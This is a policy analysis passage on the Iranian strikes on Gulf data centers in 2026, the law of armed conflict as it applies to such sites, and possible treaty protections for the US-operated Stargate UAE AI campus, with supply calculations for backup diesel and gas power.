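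*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that attacks on data centers are part of a wider strategy to harm America's Gulf allies and use up their scarce air defense missiles. On this view, a data center could be worth attacking even if it had no military users.

Iran also threatened other companies. About ten days after the first strikes, its Tasnim news agency warned that American firms supplying technology to Israel's military were legitimate targets, according to the digital rights group SMEX. The Intercept (2026) reported that Iran had labeled facilities run by Microsoft, Google and others "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

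The IRGC then named 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and JP Morgan. It accused American technology and AI firms of helping to choose and track people for assassination, and threatened to retaliate against a company's facility for every assassination in Iran after 8 p.m. on April 1, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. Amazon was not on the list, but its Bahrain site caught fire on the day of the deadline. The IRGC also told employees to leave their workplaces and told residents within a kilometer to evacuate. Such a warning could shut down a data center without a strike if enough engineers obeyed it.

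Iran's list included G42, the Emirati company that is offering "digital embassies" to foreign governments. Local ownership therefore doesn't keep a site off the list if the owner works closely with American companies.

On April 3, IRGC spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened American and Israeli facilities with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iran's power infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. The accompanying video singled out Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi, and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

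A ceasefire followed within days, but Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the threat was more than rhetoric because the IRGC had already hit commercial data centers. Iran repeated the threat through state media in October, when Press TV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) warned that another American attack could put data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables at risk.

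On November 30, CNN published an interview in which Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would strike American-owned data centers in the region if the United States resumed the war. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (quoted in Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He predicted an economic crisis worse than that of 1929. CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* called that prediction unsubstantiated and said no attack linked to the threat had been reported.

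### When a data center becomes a lawful target

Even if Amazon's buildings had been inviolable under agreements with the UAE and Bahrain, Iran would not have broken those agreements, because it was not a party to them. The law of armed conflict governed its drone strikes. That law applies equally to aggressor and victim, so whether the strikes were lawful under it does not depend on who started the war.

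Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the main targeting rules, but the same rules bind them as customary law. An attacker may aim only at military objectives, and everything else is civilian. Under the usual definition, an object is a military objective if it meets two conditions:

- by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action; and
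- destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A data center's status usually depends on its present use and intended future use. A site that processes intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI would meet the first condition. Calling a facility "critical" has no effect on the test, as another Just Security article points out.

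A data center is a lawful target only if the building itself serves the military, so the $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract that Amazon shares with Google, Microsoft and Oracle isn't enough to make a particular Amazon building one. Just Security argues that a data center also does not become a target merely because it trained an AI model that the armed forces later deployed. An AI campus would therefore have stronger legal protection if it only trained models that soldiers later used elsewhere than if it ran those models during the fighting.

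Nobody has shown publicly that any military used the three Amazon sites. Pentagon rules generally require cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on American military premises, unless an official approves an exception. A military would more plausibly have used the sites to run AI than to store files, because a nearby data center can respond faster, but that is also unproven.

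The prevailing view is that an attacker must presume an object to be civilian if there is doubt. An attacker certainly may not bomb a building to find out what the building is used for. Iran's explanation on state television, taken literally, therefore counts against Iran.

Legal commentators still differ on how confidently to call the strikes unlawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) says they were likely war crimes. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is more cautious, saying that military use could make a serious case for targeting a data center but that the public record does not establish it here. The cautious view seems right on the public evidence, although Iran had the burden of checking before it attacked.

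### Servers with civilian and military users

The harder dispute is about data centers that hold both hospital records and military software. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), accepts that such a data center may be a legitimate target. SMEX says data centers should not be lawful targets, but it also asks governments and operators to take precautions to keep them from becoming such targets.

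Under the prevailing reading, one qualifying military use turns the whole building into a military objective. Any attack on it must still be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects may not be excessive compared with the military advantage. States and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts toward that harm.

The United States and Israel hold that they do not, at least when the attacker can't hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The ICRC holds that they do, and would also expect an attacker to consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the military user. The American view would therefore give Iran more freedom to strike an American data center in the Gulf than the ICRC's view would.

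On either view, an attacker must consider foreseeable deaths or injuries outside the building, such as those caused when a hospital loses a system it needs to treat patients. Inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working, does not count. Lawyers have not settled whether civilian data is itself an "object" whose loss counts. If it isn't, the records that Amazon's customers lost for good might not count in themselves.

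If a military keeps backups of its data in several places, destroying one data center gives an attacker less advantage, which makes heavy civilian damage harder to justify. But the remaining advantage can be enough to make the building a military objective.

The law also calls for governments to take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks. They can keep military work out of commercial data centers or put it in separate buildings. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon that would allow this separation. A host and a guest could go further by banning military work at an AI campus and having outside inspectors verify the ban. That would strengthen the site's legal position, but the operator might lose valuable government customers, and Iran might not believe the inspectors.

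### What other states owe a data embassy

A government's own data may have more protection than Amazon's customers had. Rachovitsa argues that third states owe duties toward Estonia's server room in Luxembourg, and that these duties cover physical as well as cyber interference, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog.

The law of armed conflict gives firmer protection against a drone strike than the other two bodies of law she relies on. A backup of pension and business registers is a civilian object unless it also serves the armed forces. That protection would weaken if Estonia ran military systems from the same room during an occupation.

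Sovereignty gives Estonia a less direct claim. A missile that hit Estonia's server room in Luxembourg would violate Luxembourg's sovereignty, and Luxembourg could complain whether or not it had an agreement with Estonia. Estonia could argue that the attacker had also interfered with Estonian government functions, but a court would have to extend established rules to a new kind of site. Diplomatic law is the least certain basis for a claim, since Luxembourg itself says the room is not an embassy.

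The operator of a private AI campus could not use most of these arguments, but the campus would still have the ordinary protection of a civilian object. Even a government benefits from an attacker's legal duties mainly after the attack, when it seeks compensation or support. Nighat notes that the burning data centers in the Gulf made governments more eager to act at a time when the trust needed for data embassy treaties was declining.

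Compensation would also be difficult to obtain. Leeds Beckett University (2026) considers whether investment treaties could help after the strikes, which hit part of a $5.3 billion Amazon investment in the region. Such treaties normally allow claims against the host country, so Amazon would have to claim against Bahrain for damage caused by Iranian drones. It would probably have to show that Bahrain had failed to take reasonable care to protect the site, which would be hard because Bahrain was itself under attack.

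### Who defends the airspace

Amazon could reroute its customers' traffic but could not shoot down drones, because the host governments and their allies control air defense in the Gulf. A company would need the host's permission to operate its own interceptors or jamming equipment.

The defenders have to choose what to protect. If RUSI is right that Iran wants to use up their interceptors, every one a host fires to defend a server hall leaves fewer for airports, desalination plants and military bases. A host running short would have good reason to protect drinking water first. An agreement could promise an AI campus a place in the host's air defense plan, but the host would find that promise hardest to keep in a major attack, when the operator needed it most.

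Dedicated defenses would reduce this problem. Experts think the UAE may need them around its server farms, according to Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*. In September, sources told Reuters that a redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus included interceptors and jamming equipment. These would help defend against drones and missiles, but they would also make the operator more dependent on whoever controlled them.

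### Whether an American flag helps

Stargate UAE has survived eight months of threats, but this is weak evidence that a strong American presence deters attacks. Supporters of such a presence can point out that an attack on a $30 billion project with close ties to Washington could bring a severe American response, and that Iran has made its threats conditional, as a government might if it wanted to avoid that response. But the site was unfinished, and Iran may see more value in threatening it than in destroying it.

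The evidence that American ties draw attacks is stronger. The IRGC cited Amazon's support for the US military as a reason for its attack, and most of the companies on its target list were American. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for treating investment in these data centers as a loyalty test and then giving them military uses. The claim of military use is unproven for the Amazon sites. Iran also struck American bases in five Gulf countries, so even the presence of US troops did not prevent attacks.

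Both effects can be real because they apply to different governments. A Gulf host has good reason to fear a quarrel with Washington and would probably hesitate to seize an American campus. Iran was already at war with the United States when it hit Amazon, so it had much less left to fear. Stationing American soldiers on a campus would also help Iran argue that the site was a military objective.

The threats also put pressure on the hosts. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that Rezaei's warning was aimed not only at Washington but also at Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, to get the three Gulf capitals to urge the United States not to attack again. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-owned newspaper, reported his view on December 2. Gulf governments had already limited American operations from their bases, and valuable data centers within Iran's reach are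 another reason to do so. The same report quoted Trump as telling Axios on November 29 that there should be no new attack on Iran until Israel had formed a stable government. The data center operators have no say in whether the United States attacks again, and their hosts have only some influence.

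## Immunity for US-controlled AI campuses: the Abu Dhabi case

The AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi is legally closer to an Emirati asset than an American one, although Iran has threatened it as an American asset. An Emirati company is paying for it and building it on land the UAE provides. American companies are due to run the computing, but no published agreement exempts any part of the campus from Emirati law.

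### The campus in December 2026

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build five gigawatts of data centers on ten square miles and operate them with several US companies. The two governments reserved the computing capacity for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

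The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on December 8 that two buildings for its first 200 megawatts were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that they were entering commissioning, the testing stage before a data center takes on work, so they had probably not begun serving customers. The buildings account for 4% of the campus's planned capacity and are a few months behind the third-quarter 2026 target reported in The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

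The rest of the campus may be built on other sites. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report from September that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Meanwhile, Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds the data centers, is preparing the next phase at the original campus.

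### Owners, operators and power

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the most detailed public account of who controls which parts of Stargate UAE. G42 reportedly owns and funds the project, and the UAE controls the physical infrastructure through G42. American companies would supply and run the AI models, software and cloud services. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* names OpenAI and Oracle as joint operators. Nvidia is supplying its GB300 systems, according to the official launch statement, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025).

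Ownership of the chips is less clear. Under a preliminary agreement between the two governments, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Chavez expected a fifth to go to systems that G42 owns and the rest to American firms working in the UAE. That split covers the whole country, and the public terms do not specify who owns the chips in the first two buildings. An immunity clause would have to specify this, because a guest state has a much weaker claim to protect Emirati property from Emirati courts.

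The Commerce Department's announcement mentions nuclear, solar and gas power but does not name a supplier. At full capacity, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. One gigawatt would therefore be about 5% of national demand. The UAE could not treat a user that large like any other customer during a power shortage.

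### What the public US–UAE terms grant

No published text gives the campus, its operators or its equipment immunity from Emirati law, and none puts the site under US jurisdiction. The public terms deal almost entirely with keeping American technology away from China and other unapproved users.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a US export rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries, called A:5, and let certain buyers there receive advanced AI chips without a license. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries qualify: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Emirati government agencies also qualify, but state-owned companies do not automatically. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have license-free access only until April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become US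 companies by then or apply for approval. Other commercial buyers still need their own license or approval.

The rule gives the US government a say in who receives chips and what they do with them, but it places no duty on the UAE's police, judges or grid operators. If G42 became a US company, the US government would gain authority over the owner of the buildings as well as the companies running the computers, but the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi and subject to Emirati law.

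The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, is a contract between the two companies rather than a treaty, although the US and UAE governments contributed to the negotiations. Neither company has released the text. Chavez reports that it commits them to US export controls and security standards, and that a joint committee is meant to check compliance every quarter. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, which lets it avoid the UAE's courts in a dispute with G42. The arbitrator could not give orders to the UAE, however, because the UAE did not sign the agreement. The agreement also seems to cover only the cloud systems that Microsoft itself runs in G42's data centers, and Stargate UAE has no equivalent agreement.

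The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a further safeguard, a system G42 is piloting that tracks the work done on its American chips and lets US partners check in real time who is using them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it "a voluntary framework". The system would help Washington detect a forbidden user but would not stop an Emirati official from entering the server hall.

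The same embassy page mentions a more interesting precedent, a preclearance facility in Abu Dhabi where US customs officers inspect travelers before they fly to the United States. The UAE has therefore already let American officials enforce American law on its soil, though only for one narrow purpose and only on people who have chosen to make the trip.

The two governments have not fully disclosed the terms of their AI Acceleration Partnership, the framework that covers the campus, so they may have agreed on more than they have published. In October 2025, Chavez described jurisdiction over Stargate UAE as "unresolved". But a secret immunity clause would be of limited use, because a local judge who had never seen it would have no reason to release a company's servers.

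### The American request in the Philippines

The clearest proposal to give an AI site embassy-like status concerns the Philippines. In May 2026, Helberg visited a planned industrial hub of about 1,600 hectares at New Clark City, north of Manila. It would be the first physical site of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI and supply chains that the UAE joined in January 2026. According to the Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026), Helberg said the US and the Philippines had two years to negotiate "the best way to enhance investor protections in the hub". The newspaper paraphrased him as indicating that one option was to designate the hub as "a diplomatic property, similar to how embassies are governed". The site would then operate under "US common law", with protections similar to diplomatic immunity. Beltran's *Can a US-governed ‘Pax Silica’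 hub turn Philippines into a chip powerhouse?* says the hub would reportedly be the first of its kind.

The idea has two legal problems. The Vienna Convention would not cover a factory or data center without a new agreement. Also, most American contract and property law is state law, so "US common law" is not one body of law. The parties would have to choose one state's law, such as New York's, and decide which courts would apply it. Companies can already choose New York law in their contracts without changing the status of the land, so the proposal's new element was the exemption from Philippine authority.

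The Philippines refused that exemption, rejecting an American request for diplomatic immunity, according to The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*, which reported on the same visit. By August, Pacific Forum's *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US Philippine alliance* (2026) listed the American zone as "Agreed to operate without extraterritoriality and diplomatic immunity" in a comparison of the two sides' positions.

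Under Secretary Helberg said reports that Washington had sought immunity and even US jurisdiction were taken out of context, according to Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*. He also answered concerns about Manila's jurisdiction in an interview for Seth (2026), *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*. Whatever Washington first asked for, it settled for less from a treaty ally that wanted the investment. The UAE has more money than the Philippines and needs American capital less, so it would probably be harder to persuade.

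### Saudi hubs and American control of chips

A second proposal would use Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law to reassure Washington about its chips. In May 2025, EnterpriseAM, a business news service, relayed a Bloomberg report that the law "could enable US control over its computing power" in data embassies. The aim would be to keep China from acquiring advanced military AI through Saudi companies such as the state-owned AI developer Humain.

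The draft Saudi law would not by itself give the United States control of computing power, because its easiest option for a private company leaves the machines under Saudi law. The United States would need a bilateral agreement that covered the equipment and specified who could use it. Saudi Arabia could sign one, but Humain was planning to own and run its Nvidia systems itself, so the kingdom would have to give up control of its national project.

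Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* described the draft more generously, saying foreign operators would "answer only to the laws of their home nations". In the same article, Stephen Beard, a property dealmaker at Knight Frank in Dubai, called the law "optically a fantastic move" but asked who decides the law in Saudi Arabia. His question is a fair objection to any immunity that exists only in the host country's own statute.

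### Bases and oil as comparisons

Other writers compare Gulf data centers to military bases or oil fields without proposing any special legal status for them. Kody McKinley's *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025) has a section headed "Data Centers Are the New Military Bases", but the comparison refers to the influence they give Washington, and the article says that the deals "are not treaties". It recommends technical controls and contracts that automatically reduce a partner's computing quota after a violation. These measures would protect the United States against misuse by the host or its companies, whereas immunity would protect the operator against the host's police and courts.

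CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that the United States and the Gulf are coming to depend on each other, the United States for energy and capital and the Gulf for chips. It mentions the Emirati and Saudi "digital embassies" as a way for foreign governments and firms to operate under their own laws, but it does not propose American immunity. G42 offers its own digital embassies to customers, and they would not give its landlord the legal status of a foreign power.

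The Abu Dhabi campus is less protected than comparisons to US military bases suggest. A US base in the Gulf has a negotiated agreement on the status of its troops, while the campus has export rules and commercial contracts.

### American authority over an American operator

The United States would still have some authority over the campus without a treaty. International law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. The US government could order OpenAI to hand over records from Abu Dhabi or to stop serving a customer there, and could punish OpenAI in the United States if the company refused.

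*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far this kind of authority might reach, using public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of total investment value. Projects operated by domestic companies accounted for 11% and those operated by Chinese companies for 5%. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share was 56% by value.

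They then combined this with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If US companies also operate 48% of the remaining 46%, Washington could claim authority over about 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

That figure is a rough guide at best. It uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and 36% of the value in the sample had no identified operator. The sample may also over-represent projects with American involvement, because the researchers asked an AI search tool about "sovereign" projects and partnerships with large companies. The data end in 2024, before the Abu Dhabi campus existed. Still, the main finding is plausible, and Stargate UAE fits it, with an Emirati owner and American operators.

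Richardson and colleagues caution that a claim of jurisdiction does not amount to control. Several governments can claim authority over the same machines, and the outcome depends on which of them can enforce an order. In Abu Dhabi, that would usually be the government that has police there.

Suppose the UAE ordered OpenAI to hand over a customer's files and Washington ordered it to refuse. The American order would give OpenAI a reason to refuse, but it would not protect OpenAI's engineers from arrest or its servers from seizure. Only immunity from Emirati enforcement would do that, and only the UAE can grant it. Washington can also stop work much more easily than it can keep work going. It can order an American operator to switch off a cluster, but if the UAE cuts the power, Washington cannot restore it by giving OpenAI an order.

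### Rewriting Estonia's treaty for one gigawatt

Nighat points out that data embassies have no standard legal model, so each pair of states has to write its own treaty on jurisdiction, oversight and access. Estonia's ten-article agreement with Luxembourg is the best starting point. The illustrative clauses below adapt it to a one-gigawatt campus that American companies run in buildings owned by G42. Neither the United States nor the UAE has proposed them.

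A US agreement modeled on Estonia's would first need different definitions. Estonia's agreement protects equipment that Estonia owns, but the US government would probably own nothing at the Abu Dhabi campus, so the same wording would not cover the equipment there.

> The campus means the land and buildings listed in Annex A, including their substations, cooling plant, fuel stores and network rooms. Protected equipment means the servers, chips and storage devices that are registered in Annex B and operated by a company listed in Annex C.

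The two governments should be able to change the annexes by exchanging letters, because the UAE may spread the later phases across the country. Chips that G42 operates for itself should stay off the register and would need separate halls, so that an Emirati official with a lawful reason to inspect G42's machines would not have to walk past OpenAI's.

### A state or a company as holder

> The immunities in this agreement belong to the United States. The companies listed in Annex C benefit from these immunities while operating protected equipment. The United States may waive an immunity, and shall do so where the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not expose the equipment or its contents.

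The immunity should belong to the United States. If OpenAI or Oracle held it, the UAE would have to ask the company to give up its own protection in any dispute. If the United States holds it, the UAE can complain to a government that has other interests in the relationship and can remove a company that abuses the arrangement. The duty to waive immunity is modeled on the 1946 convention on the privileges of the United Nations, which puts a similar duty on the secretary-general for UN officials.

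But the agreement must name the companies, because Russia's lease at Baikonur did not protect even a Russian state company from bailiffs. The companies' protection would also depend on Washington, which could threaten to waive it in an unrelated dispute with them.

### Commercial use

> Selling computing services is a permitted use. The campus remains protected against entry, and protected equipment remains protected against seizure. Selling these services does not give any company immunity from lawsuits, taxes or liability for harm.

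Commercial use would defeat the immunity unless the treaty provided for such use. Most countries no longer protect a foreign state's property from seizure if the state uses it for business, and a private company's property never had that protection. Estonia's agreement avoids the problem by covering only government data. But two states can agree to protect commercial property, just as they can exempt it from customs duties.

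The protection should be narrow, because these companies will have suppliers, employees and neighbors with real claims against them. For example, a builder could sue an operator in Abu Dhabi over unpaid bills. If the builder won, it would collect from a bond that the operator had posted in advance, and the servers would keep running.

The agreement should leave out military work. According to Stan, the protections under discussion include housing the most sensitive military workloads inside mountains. Those sites would fit better under the two countries' defense agreement. Listing them alongside commercial data halls would help Iran argue that every site on the list was a military objective.

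### Entry in a fire

> Civil defense crews may enter without consent if life is in immediate danger or a fire could spread beyond the campus. A campus officer shall accompany them if this causes no delay. They may not search, copy or remove protected equipment. They may cut power only to the buildings in danger, and shall let the operator restore it within two hours of declaring those buildings safe.

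The broad presumption of consent in Estonia's agreement suits a small, often empty server room. A gigawatt campus would have staff at all hours who could let firefighters in, and its operator would have much more to lose from a false alarm. Under this clause, the fire commander decides on entry when lives or neighbors are at risk, and the campus officer decides in all other cases. Police and intelligence officers would need consent even if they arrived with the firefighters.

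The limit on cutting power is a response to the firefighters' shutdown of Amazon's UAE data center in March 2026. A fire commander might reasonably refuse to work near live equipment, so the limit applies to each building separately. The operator could reduce the problem further by training its own fire brigade with the local one.

### The utility guarantee

> The UAE and the Emirate of Abu Dhabi shall ensure delivery of 1,000 megawatts at the meters listed in Annex D, along with the water supply and road access the campus needs. They shall not reduce supply because of a political, commercial or legal dispute. In a shortage, they may reduce it only under the same published rules that apply to other large users, and not below the level in Annex D that keeps the equipment safe.

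Luxembourg promised Estonia a room in "full working condition", but that wording is too vague for a site that needs as much power as a large city. The new clause specifies an amount of power and a place where both sides can measure it. It does not put the campus ahead of hospitals and homes, because no government would keep such a promise in a severe blackout, so it would be worth little to the operator.

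Making a deliberate cut expensive is harder. If the campus contained $10 billion of chips with a useful life of five years, each idle day would waste about $5.5 million of their value. The UAE could place $500 million with a bank outside both countries, enough to cover about three months of idle time. Payments would start automatically when the meters showed a cut that the shortage rules did not allow. Both governments would need live access to the meter readings. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*, the World Economic Forum's guidance similarly calls for continuous monitoring and open reporting of uptime.

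The guarantee could not cover an attack by a third state. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that no agreement with a host can guarantee the physical safety of the computers. The UAE could still promise to reconnect the campus as quickly as its own essential services.

### The remaining articles and ratification

The other articles need smaller changes:

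| Subject | Estonia and Luxembourg | One-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All stored data count as Estonia's archives | Emirati authorities request foreign customers' data and model weights through the United States, which answers within 24 hours if a life is at risk |
| Staff | No personal immunity | No immunity from arrest for crimes, but no travel bans over a company's debts, and entry within a day for listed technicians |
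| Disputes | Three arbitrators, with no emergency procedure | A standing panel that can issue binding orders within 48 hours |
| Ending the agreement | 24 months' notice | 24 months' notice, full supply until the last day, and a right to export registered equipment |

The UAE's Federal Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, ratifies treaties. Abu Dhabi should also sign the annex on power and water, because the constitution leaves natural resources to each emirate. A federal promise would be weaker if the emirate's utilities had not accepted it.

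In the United States, the president could sign the document as an executive agreement without a vote in Congress, as presidents have done with most status-of-forces agreements. This would be quick, but a later president could easily withdraw. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The third option is a law passed by a simple majority in both houses. This is probably the best fit because the UAE would want American promises in return, above all about chips. The Commerce Department granted the July 2026 upgrade by a rule that took effect immediately, without public comment, and could withdraw it the same way. An act of Congress could limit that power.

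### Objections from the host

The UAE has good reason to refuse. For decades before independence in 1971, Britain exercised jurisdiction over many foreigners in the sheikhdoms that became the UAE. An agreement that kept Emirati police out of an American enclave would look like a return to that system, even if it did not change the border.

The property is also largely Emirati. Estonia asked Luxembourg to protect Estonian servers, and the United States asks host countries to respect American troops. In Abu Dhabi, the United States would be asking the UAE to give up authority over buildings that an Emirati company had paid for. G42 might welcome protection from its own government's inspectors, which would give that government another reason to refuse.

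Immunity would also hinder law enforcement. If an employee stole from an Emirati bank that stored its records on the campus, the police should not have to ask the US government for files a few miles away. The draft avoids this by applying the request procedure only to foreign customers. But criminals can use foreign accounts, and a slow American response could ruin an investigation.

The UAE might also ask what it would gain from granting immunity. It has already obtained license-free chips for its government agencies without publicly granting any. It received its first batch of advanced Nvidia chips by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy. The United States would have had more leverage if it had asked for a treaty before the chips arrived.

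### The case for signing one

The strongest argument for a treaty is that the present arrangement leaves both sides vulnerable. Chavez warns that without a clear legal structure, the host's sovereignty over the buildings could override American influence, whatever the parties intended. Brookings adds that local law may let a host compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and that the cost of relocating would give the host leverage in a crisis. The UAE, which is spending billions on the buildings, worries that they would be nearly useless if Washington cut off chips, spare parts or software.

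Under a treaty, the UAE could promise not to seize equipment or cut power in a dispute, in exchange for a US promise not to withdraw export approval or order a shutdown without notice and a hearing, except in a real security emergency. Each government would give up leverage it might want to keep, but companies and lenders would have more reason to commit money to the remaining 4.8 gigawatts.

The UAE could also offer better financial security than most hosts. The Federal Register rule puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, so the UAE could afford a $500 million deposit, and its leaders would have much larger assets to consider before breaking the agreement. The country also has some experience with data embassies. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the UAE had recently made data embassy agreements with France and Italy, but did not describe their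 terms.

Full embassy status is still unlikely, since the Philippines refused it and the UAE has less reason to accept it. A narrower agreement on power, seizure, entry during a fire and the removal of equipment would protect the companies in the most likely disputes and leave Emirati criminal law in force. Washington's next opportunity to ask for this agreement is April 6, 2027, when G42 and Core42 lose their license-free access to chips unless they have become American companies or the Commerce Department has approved them again.

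## Power, water, roads and airspace compared across the cases

Even a well-drafted utility guarantee can fail, so the operator of a campus in Abu Dhabi would also need to know how long the site could run without the host's support. The table shows how earlier sites fared. The last column omits confidentiality for the military sites because public accounts rarely show whether anyone read secret material there.

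| Site | Legal form | Who controlled the supplies | What the host or attacker did | How long the site lasted | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US embassy, Tehran, 1979 | Diplomatic mission | Iran: streets and utilities | Let militants seize the compound, then backed them | A little over three hours | Some confidentiality, because staff destroyed part of the files |
| Mexico's embassy, Quito, 2024 | Diplomatic mission | Ecuador: streets and utilities | Sent in police to arrest one man | Less than a night | Possession of the building, but not normal work |
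| Argentina's embassy, Caracas, 2024–25 | Diplomatic mission | Venezuela: mains power, water and access | Cut power and water, surrounded the building | About three months on rationed backup power | Confidentiality and possession, while the forces stayed outside |
| Estonia's data embassy, Luxembourg | Special treaty | Luxembourg: power, cooling and access | Nothing publicly known | In use since 2019 | All three, but untested |
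| US bases in the Gulf, 2025–26 | Basing agreements and SOFAs | Hosts: airspace and most outer gates | Hosts refused some missions; Iran struck the bases | Some missions stopped within days, but US forces stayed | Possession, and availability in part |
| Guantánamo, 1964 | Lease with no end date | Cuba: water. United States: power and the sea route | Cut the water for good | A week on stored water at normal use, then indefinitely | Possession and availability |
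| Incirlik, 2016 | Defense agreement | Turkey: mains power, gates and airspace | Cut power for six days, closed the airspace for about one | All six days, on generators | Possession, and availability apart from flights |
| Karshi-Khanabad, 2005 | Basing agreement | Uzbekistan: land and air access | Gave 180 days' notice | About four months | Possession of movable equipment |
| Manas, 2009–14 | Basing agreement | Kyrgyzstan: the airport | Gave notice, took more money, later ended the agreement | About five more years | Availability until the end |
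| Baikonur, 1999 and 2023 | Lease to 2050 | Kazakhstan: power, fuel and access | Banned launches; later froze a Russian company's property | Launches stopped at once, but Russia still uses the site | Possession of the launch pads |
| Amazon's Gulf sites, 2026 | Commercial property; Bahrain's host statute covered some data | Hosts: utilities, fire services and air defense | Iranian drones hit the buildings | Services failed almost at once | Possession, but some customers lost data for good |

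The three embassies had the strongest legal protection, but all of them stopped working normally. Guantánamo kept operating even though its lease did not guarantee a water supply. Stored supplies and outside deliveries kept Guantánamo and Incirlik running, but a one-gigawatt campus would need far more of both.

### A day on diesel

At full load, a one-gigawatt campus uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, including cooling. Cummins' *Generator set data sheet* (2023) lists a large data center generator that burns 664 liters of diesel an hour to produce 2,680 kilowatts, or 0.248 liters per kilowatt-hour. The figures in Cummins' *Generator set data sheet* for a smaller model work out to 0.249. At about 0.25 liters per kilowatt-hour, supplying the whole campus from diesel generators would take 6 million liters a day. That would fill 200 road tankers of 30,000 liters, with one arriving about every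 seven minutes.

The operator would need about 373 of the larger generators, plus spares. With one of the standard radiators, each generator loses 12.1% of its output for every 10 °C above 40 °C, so the operator would need about 24 more at 45 °C. A better radiator keeps full output up to 50 °C, so it would be well worth buying in the Gulf.

The main difficulty with diesel is getting it through the gate, not its price. At an assumed $1 a liter, a day's fuel would cost $6 million, only slightly more than the $5.5 million a day that $10 billion of chips lose in value while idle. Data centers commonly store enough fuel for a day or two. A 30-day reserve would take 180 million liters, or three tanks of 60,000 cubic meters, a common size at oil terminals. The fuel would cost about $180 million, which a $30 billion project could afford. But diesel deteriorates in storage, so the operator would have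 to keep using and replacing it, and large fuel tanks are easy targets for drones.

The operator could make the same tanks last 300 days by pausing training and running only a tenth of the load, for hospitals and other urgent users. It should agree with its customers beforehand on who gets the remaining capacity, because that would be very hard to decide during a cut.

### Gas, sunlight and nuclear fuel

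An operator with a gas plant on the campus would not need the grid but would still depend on the host's pipeline. The most efficient common design, a combined-cycle plant, uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second, steam-powered turbine. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Natural gas combined-cycle power plants increased utilization with improved technology* (2023), newer American plants of this type use 6,960 British thermal units (Btu) of heat to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so these plants are about 49% efficient.

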